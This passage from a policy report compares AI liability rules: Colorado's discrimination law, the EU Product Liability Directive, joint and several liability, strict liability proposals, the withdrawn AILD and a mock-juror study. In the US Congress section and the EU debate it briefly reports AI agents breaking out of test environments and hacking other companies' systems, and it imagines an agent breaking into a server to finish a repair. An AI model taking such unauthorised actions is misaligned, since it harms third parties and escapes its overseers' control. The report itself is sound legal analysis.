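These factors suit AI better than a strict division between sound and defective components, because they allow a court to hold the lab partly responsible for a danger that it could have foreseen and cheaply reduced. But they make it hard for a company to know its exposure in advance, because two reasonable courts could weigh the same facts differently. In the chatbot case, the companies' expertise would support holding all three liable, while efficiency would support making the lab responsible for one precaution and the clinic for another.

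### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved on 14 May 2026, requires courts to divide liability between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. If someone brings a claim under the state's discrimination laws over such a decision, the court must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law replaces the state's earlier AI law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

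A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, advertised, documented or otherwise provided for. An employer that buys shift-scheduling software and uses it to reject applicants cannot pass liability to the developer. The law creates no new joint and several liability but leaves existing rules on it in place.

Fine-tuners can also become developers under the Colorado law if they deliberately change a tool's intended use so that it starts to influence these decisions. When an unaffiliated company makes such a change, the original company no longer counts as a developer. A company also does not count as a developer if its component ends up in such a tool without its actual knowledge. The lab behind a general-purpose model may therefore have no share of the liability under the Colorado law, whereas under the PLD it remains liable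 if its model was a defective component.

The law also limits how companies can divide liability between themselves. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to do this mostly by contract, since both are usually corporations. Colorado will not enforce a clause that makes one company cover the other's liability for the other's own part in discrimination, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse a properly documented tool. This rule protects a small employer that has to accept a large developer's standard terms, and it still lets both companies buy insurance.

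The law gives victims some help with evidence. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must explain what part the tool played and how the person can ask for details, including the name of the tool's developer. That would spare the rejected job applicant in Mozilla's report the first steps of her search. But only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue.

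Colorado's law would not help the depressed patient, because her claim concerns an injury rather than discrimination. The law also excludes chatbots that only provide information, as long as nobody intends them for the decisions it covers and their terms of use forbid that use. Colorado's rule covers only discrimination, which the PLD leaves out, so the two hardly overlap.

### Who pays when one company is insolvent

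Suppose a court finds the lab 50% at fault for the patient's loss, the mental health company 30% and the clinic 20%, and the mental health company is insolvent. In the United States, how much money she can recover depends on the state. Some states make each company pay only its own share, and others apply joint and several liability. Many compromise by making a company liable for the whole loss only if its fault reaches a threshold, which Nguyen and colleagues report is most commonly 50% or 51%.

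| Rule | Most the lab must pay | Most the clinic must pay | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays its share | 50,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Joint and several from 50% fault | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Joint and several from 51% fault | 50,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |

A difference of one percentage point in the threshold changes what the patient recovers by 30,000. She would recover even less if the court found the lab not liable because the component it supplied was sound. If the court then divided all the fault between the other two companies in the same three-to-two ratio, the clinic's share would be 40%. In a state where each company pays only its own share, she would recover 40,000.

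Her own conduct can also reduce or eliminate her compensation. Suppose the jury finds her 1% at fault because she ignored a warning to see a doctor. A state may simply deduct 1% from her compensation, but a state that applies contributory negligence gives her nothing. Under that rule, shifting a little blame from the AI to the victim, as some mock jurors did, can decide the case.

Under the PLD, the patient does not need to prove each company's share of the fault. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, she can recover the full 100,000 from any of them, and no contract can limit her claim. If the lab pays, it has a right of recourse against the others under national law.

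If the clinic is also liable because it used its own brand, and national law follows the same shares, the lab could recover 20,000 from the clinic and would bear the other 80,000 itself. If national law also divided the insolvent company's 30,000 between the lab and the clinic in proportion to their fault, the lab would end up paying about 71,400 and the clinic about 28,600.

The PLD has an exception that protects small software firms from recourse claims. Suppose the mental health company had bought a safety filter from a start-up and agreed in the contract not to seek recourse. If the filter was defective, the patient could still claim compensation from the start-up, but the mental health company could not recover from it any compensation it had paid the patient. The start-up must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the filter on the market. Its size is assessed together with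 that of any partner or linked companies, so a large lab cannot use a small subsidiary to qualify.

Joint and several liability protects the patient only if a solvent company is liable. If the lab's model was not defective and the clinic did not brand the chatbot, the insolvent mental health company may be the only one liable under the PLD. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases, but they do not have to. If there is no scheme, she can only try to prove under national law that the clinic or the lab was at fault, without the help she would have had under the AILD.

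## The case for strict liability and the case against further EU rules

Some lawyers and campaigners want to go further than Botero Arcila and introduce strict liability, so that victims would not have to prove fault, at least when a general-purpose or high-risk system has harmed them. The European Commission, several national governments and the technology industry think existing EU law is enough and that another liability instrument would add cost.

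### Payment without proof of fault

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued for strict liability in November 2023, while the AILD was still before Parliament. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, asked lawmakers to apply strict liability to general-purpose systems above a size threshold of 10^23 arithmetic operations, which was low enough to include Meta's Llama 2. For other high-risk systems, she accepted fault-based liability but wanted the defendant to disprove fault.

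Botero Arcila begins her case for strict liability with the limits of disclosure. A court can order a developer to hand over its records, but even machine-learning experts may be unable to say why a large model produced a particular output. The court must also decide how careful the developer should have been, although the field has no accepted standard. Judges in patent cases rely on expert witnesses, but that works only if the experts understand the technology. Strict liability would avoid the problem because the court would not have to decide whether the developer had been careful enough.

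Fernandez also argues that fault-based liability does not limit the scale of a risky activity. A careful driver who drives twice as far will cause roughly twice as many accidents, but a fault rule does not make him liable for any of them. She takes this point from Buiten and colleagues, on whom Botero Arcila also relies. Fernandez adds that developers disclaim liability in their contracts and share little information, which leaves smaller companies with risks they cannot assess.

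Andrea Bertolini, a private law scholar, reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee. Bertolini recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator liable to the victim. The operator is whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use. It would take out insurance, build the cost into its prices and recover what it could from the other companies in the chain.

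Bertolini cares more about compensation than about incentives. He finds that victims brought few claims under the EU's 1985 product liability rules and won even fewer. He sees no evidence that those rules made manufacturers invest more in safety, and gives more credit to safety regulation and reputation.

The Future of Life Institute has since drafted model bills for American states. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths within a year or more than a billion dollars in property damage. All frontier developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable. The act would exempt companies that only use the model or build on it from this liability, but they could still be liable under other laws.

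The Future of Life Institute's (2026) product liability bill covers harm from defective models more generally. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be jointly and severally liable, with shares that reflect what each contributed. The depressed patient in the chatbot example would have to rely on this bill because her loss is far from catastrophic. The bill divides liability in a similar way to Botero Arcila's proposal, but a claim depends on a defect rather than on fault.

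Members of the US Congress are considering related ideas. On 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, a federal safety bill for frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, if an AI agent told to repair some software broke into another company's server to do it, that company could claim compensation from the agent's developer.

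The sponsors had such cases in mind. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The rule appears to depend on what the model did rather than on how careful its developer was, but courts would still have to decide whose intentions count. It would probably not help the patient, because she used the chatbot herself and so is hardly a third party.

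The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and is not law. Representative Lori Trahan's separate draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Nicholas Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

### The case that existing law is enough

The Commission withdrew the AILD because it saw no prospect of agreement, and the history of the negotiations supports that judgement. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes how France led the opposition among member states. France doubted that countries with their own liability law needed the directive, and by October 2024 it thought the bill might "do more harm than good". Czechia objected that no court cases showed a need for new rules. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no procedure like the AILD's early disclosure of evidence, so they would have had to change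 how their civil courts work.

These objections have a reasonable basis. National fault law is general enough to cover new kinds of harm, and the PLD already gives people harmed by defective software a right to disclosure of evidence and presumptions in their favour. The PLD is only now taking effect, so nobody yet knows how much it will leave unsolved. Another instrument would require companies to learn a second set of rules that partly overlaps with the first. In January 2025, a draft opinion for Parliament's internal market committee recommended rejecting the AILD for that reason.

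Rissanen reports in *EU drops AI Liability Directive* that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the same centre-right group as Axel Voss, considered the directive flawed and unnecessary. CCIA Europe, which represents major technology companies, praised the withdrawal as a win for innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has maintained her position since the reported break-ins by AI agents. Jahangir (2026) recounts in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that she repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

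Even Bertolini's ranking of four options gives this side some support, because he placed keeping the AILD unchanged below withdrawing it. He expected national courts to avoid the directive's complicated presumptions and use rules they knew, and he expected its existence to make it harder to pass something better.

### Whether 27 national regimes cost more

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, replies that neither the AI Act nor the PLD can replace the AILD, since the AI Act does not settle who pays for harm and the PLD covers different damage. In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (Lagodinsky, 2025), he gives two examples. In one, AI damages professional equipment. In the other, someone at home uses a faultless AI tool to write an application that harms a third party.

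In the incidents with AI agents, for example, a company whose systems an agent broke into cannot claim under the PLD, because only individuals can. It would have to sue under national law, and the outcome might differ between countries. These companies have a possible claim, so the dispute is about how predictable and costly it is.

Voss and his Italian colleague Brando Benifei raised a different objection in an April 2025 letter to the Commission. They said negotiators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the AILD would cover them. If so, the Commission cannot easily use the AI Act to justify abandoning the AILD.

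The critics argue, contrary to the Commission, that common EU liability rules would lower costs. The think tank CEPS, in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025), points out that an AI company faces 27 national liability regimes and 27 sets of court procedure. Legal advice on a country costs much the same however many customers a company has there, so small companies suffer most. Voss likewise warned that legal uncertainty would favour the largest technology firms.

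Differences between national laws plausibly add to companies' costs, but the evidence is thin. CEPS cites a 2020 estimate by the European Parliament's research service that new AI liability rules could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy. That figure includes wider effects, such as fewer accidents, and predates the proposed AI Liability Directive by two years. The Commission's forecast for the directive was much smaller and covered only the AI market. Neither figure measures how much companies spend on dealing with differences between national laws.

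Nannini argues that the withdrawal was meant to reduce complexity but increased it, and that European start-ups will bear most of the burden. His paper is a policy analysis based on legal texts and earlier reports. His most direct support is a 2020 study for Parliament, according to which differences in liability law lead companies to develop different products for different countries. He does not compare companies' costs before and after the withdrawal.

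The AILD would also have left much of the fragmentation in place. It set minimum rules, so member states could keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims, and it left the meaning of fault to national law. CEPS therefore wants a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, with a reversed burden of proof and joint liability that extends up the value chain to model developers.

Botero Arcila's proposal is open to the same objection. Common rules on evidence would spare companies some of the differences between national laws, but courts in Lisbon and Warsaw could still disagree about what a careful deployer should have done. To get most of the savings that CEPS promises, the EU would have to define the duties of developers and deployers as well as how victims prove a breach. France and the other sceptical governments would probably find that harder to accept than the AILD.

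### Proving fault without explaining the model

If a victim had to explain a model's internal workings, Fernandez's doubts about disclosure would be a decisive objection to fault-based liability. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposes a way round this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He defends negligence, the main form of fault-based liability in American law, as the best foundation for governing general-purpose models, but he wants courts to develop it.

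Ramakrishnan's main tool comes from product liability. If the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, a court can infer a defect even if nobody has found the faulty part. He would let courts similarly infer that the developer was careless if a model malfunctioned by doing something closely resembling an intentional wrong or a crime, or by clearly falling short of the safe performance people could legitimately expect. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

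An AI agent that empties a stranger's bank account would be an easy case, and a chatbot that urges a suicidal patient to harm herself probably would be too. A chatbot that gives plausible but mistaken advice about medication is harder, because doctors sometimes make such mistakes without being careless. Ramakrishnan also proposes that courts extend the developer's duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

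This supports Botero Arcila's position because it shows that a fault-based system can handle some opaque failures. It goes beyond access to documents and resembles the presumptions she favours. But the jury can still find that the developer took due care, in which case the victim receives nothing.

Bertolini argues that some harm will occur despite careful design and investment in safety, and that the injured person should not have to bear the loss. This is the hardest problem for Botero Arcila's proposal. She can answer by putting the most dangerous uses under strict liability, but many cases will then depend on which uses count as most dangerous.

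The two camps are closer on ordinary high-risk systems. Fernandez would keep fault-based liability for these systems but reverse the burden of proof. Bertolini prefers strict liability, but thinks a clear fault-based rule tied to the AI Act would still be a commendable improvement. If confined to high-risk systems, Botero Arcila's proposal would be close to Bertolini's second choice.

### One payer or several

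Joint and several liability helps a victim only after a court has found at least one company liable. If the patient cannot show whether the lab's training or the mental health company's fine-tuning caused the harmful advice, the rule may never apply. Bertolini therefore considers it an insufficient answer to uncertain causation. The single operator he proposes would have to pay the victim first and argue about causes with the other companies later.

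It is less clear who that operator would be. The mental health company controls how the chatbot behaves, the clinic decides which patients use it, and both profit from it. Bertolini suggests that lawmakers could instead use the AI Act's categories of provider and deployer, which would fit existing law better but again leave two potential defendants. If a single liable party goes bankrupt, the patient has nobody else to claim from, so Bertolini's model depends heavily on insurance.

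The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues illustrates another drawback of dividing fault. Each of the 199 participants judged two of four cases. They first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system, then divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any. One participant first assigned 15% of the fault to the AI. The table compares that participant's second answer with two ways of redistributing the AI's share.

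| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, with 15% for the AI | 10% | 40% | 35% |
| If the deployer took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| The participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the loss were $100,000 and the state deducted the victim's share, she would recover $75,000 instead of $90,000. The deployer would be better off than before, although its product had failed.

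This answer was atypical. Participants blamed the AI in only 97 of the 389 answers that passed the attention checks. Under the stricter measure, which allows for proportional growth, the victim took on an excess share in 13 of 95 usable answers, and only the user did in another 13. Participants blamed the AI most often when the researchers had given the deployer a causal role, which suggests that some of the blame belonged with the deployer from the start.

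In a third round, the researchers taught participants how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a live calculator showed the result. Some learned about joint and several liability, and others about rules that bar a victim from compensation if she is partly at fault. Participants rarely moved their percentages across the threshold that would change who paid. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would distort their findings in response.

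That would protect a victim when jurors shift blame from the deployer to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift it to the victim herself, because the court deducts her own share first. A system that divides liability by fault, as Botero Arcila recommends, needs some safeguard against this, such as Wendehorst's idea of treating the deployer like an employer. The danger is probably smaller in the EU because judges rather than juries decide almost all such cases, but judges also have to quantify each party's share of the blame.

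### Reaching those who can prevent the harm

A rule that makes one party pay works best if that party can reduce the risk. De Chiara and colleagues (2025) study this with an economic model of hallucinations, which are cases where an AI system presents false information as fact. They compare holding developers liable with holding liable the operators that use their systems (called deployers in this report). Making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and the best rule may change as the technology develops.

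A law firm can check every case that an AI system cites, so liability gives it a reason to do so. For a clinic whose chatbot talks to hundreds of patients at night, reading the conversations may cost more than the harm it would prevent. Liability would then raise the clinic's costs without making the chatbot safer. This result is theoretical and does not show how often deployers respond to liability in practice. But it favours Botero Arcila's case-by-case approach over a law that always makes the same party pay, although that approach makes companies' liability harder to predict.

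Supporters of strict liability would place it on developers partly because developers control the model. LawAI, a legal research organisation, answers the charge that strict liability hampers innovation by saying that it does no more than "make AI developers pay for the harm they cause". On this view, a model that does more good than harm should still be worth releasing.

Ramakrishnan gives a reason to doubt this, which is that a developer earns only part of the benefit its model creates. Suppose a carefully tested model brings society benefits of 100 and causes harm of 40, while its developer earns 30. Under strict liability the developer would lose 10 by releasing the model, so society would forgo a net gain of 60. Under negligence the developer would release it, but the victims would bear the harm of 40 so that others could benefit. Negligence is better for innovation in this example,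 but it is hard to call fair to the victims.

Ramakrishnan also shares Rane's concern that liability can reward developers for not knowing about risks, and adds that it discourages them from disclosing the risks they do find. He does not think courts or legislators can fix this by adjusting liability rules. He proposes regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers look for risks and reduce them.

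Here the Commission has a stronger case for relying on the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, described requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. With these powers the office may uncover a danger that no victim could have found, but the powers don't provide compensation to anyone.
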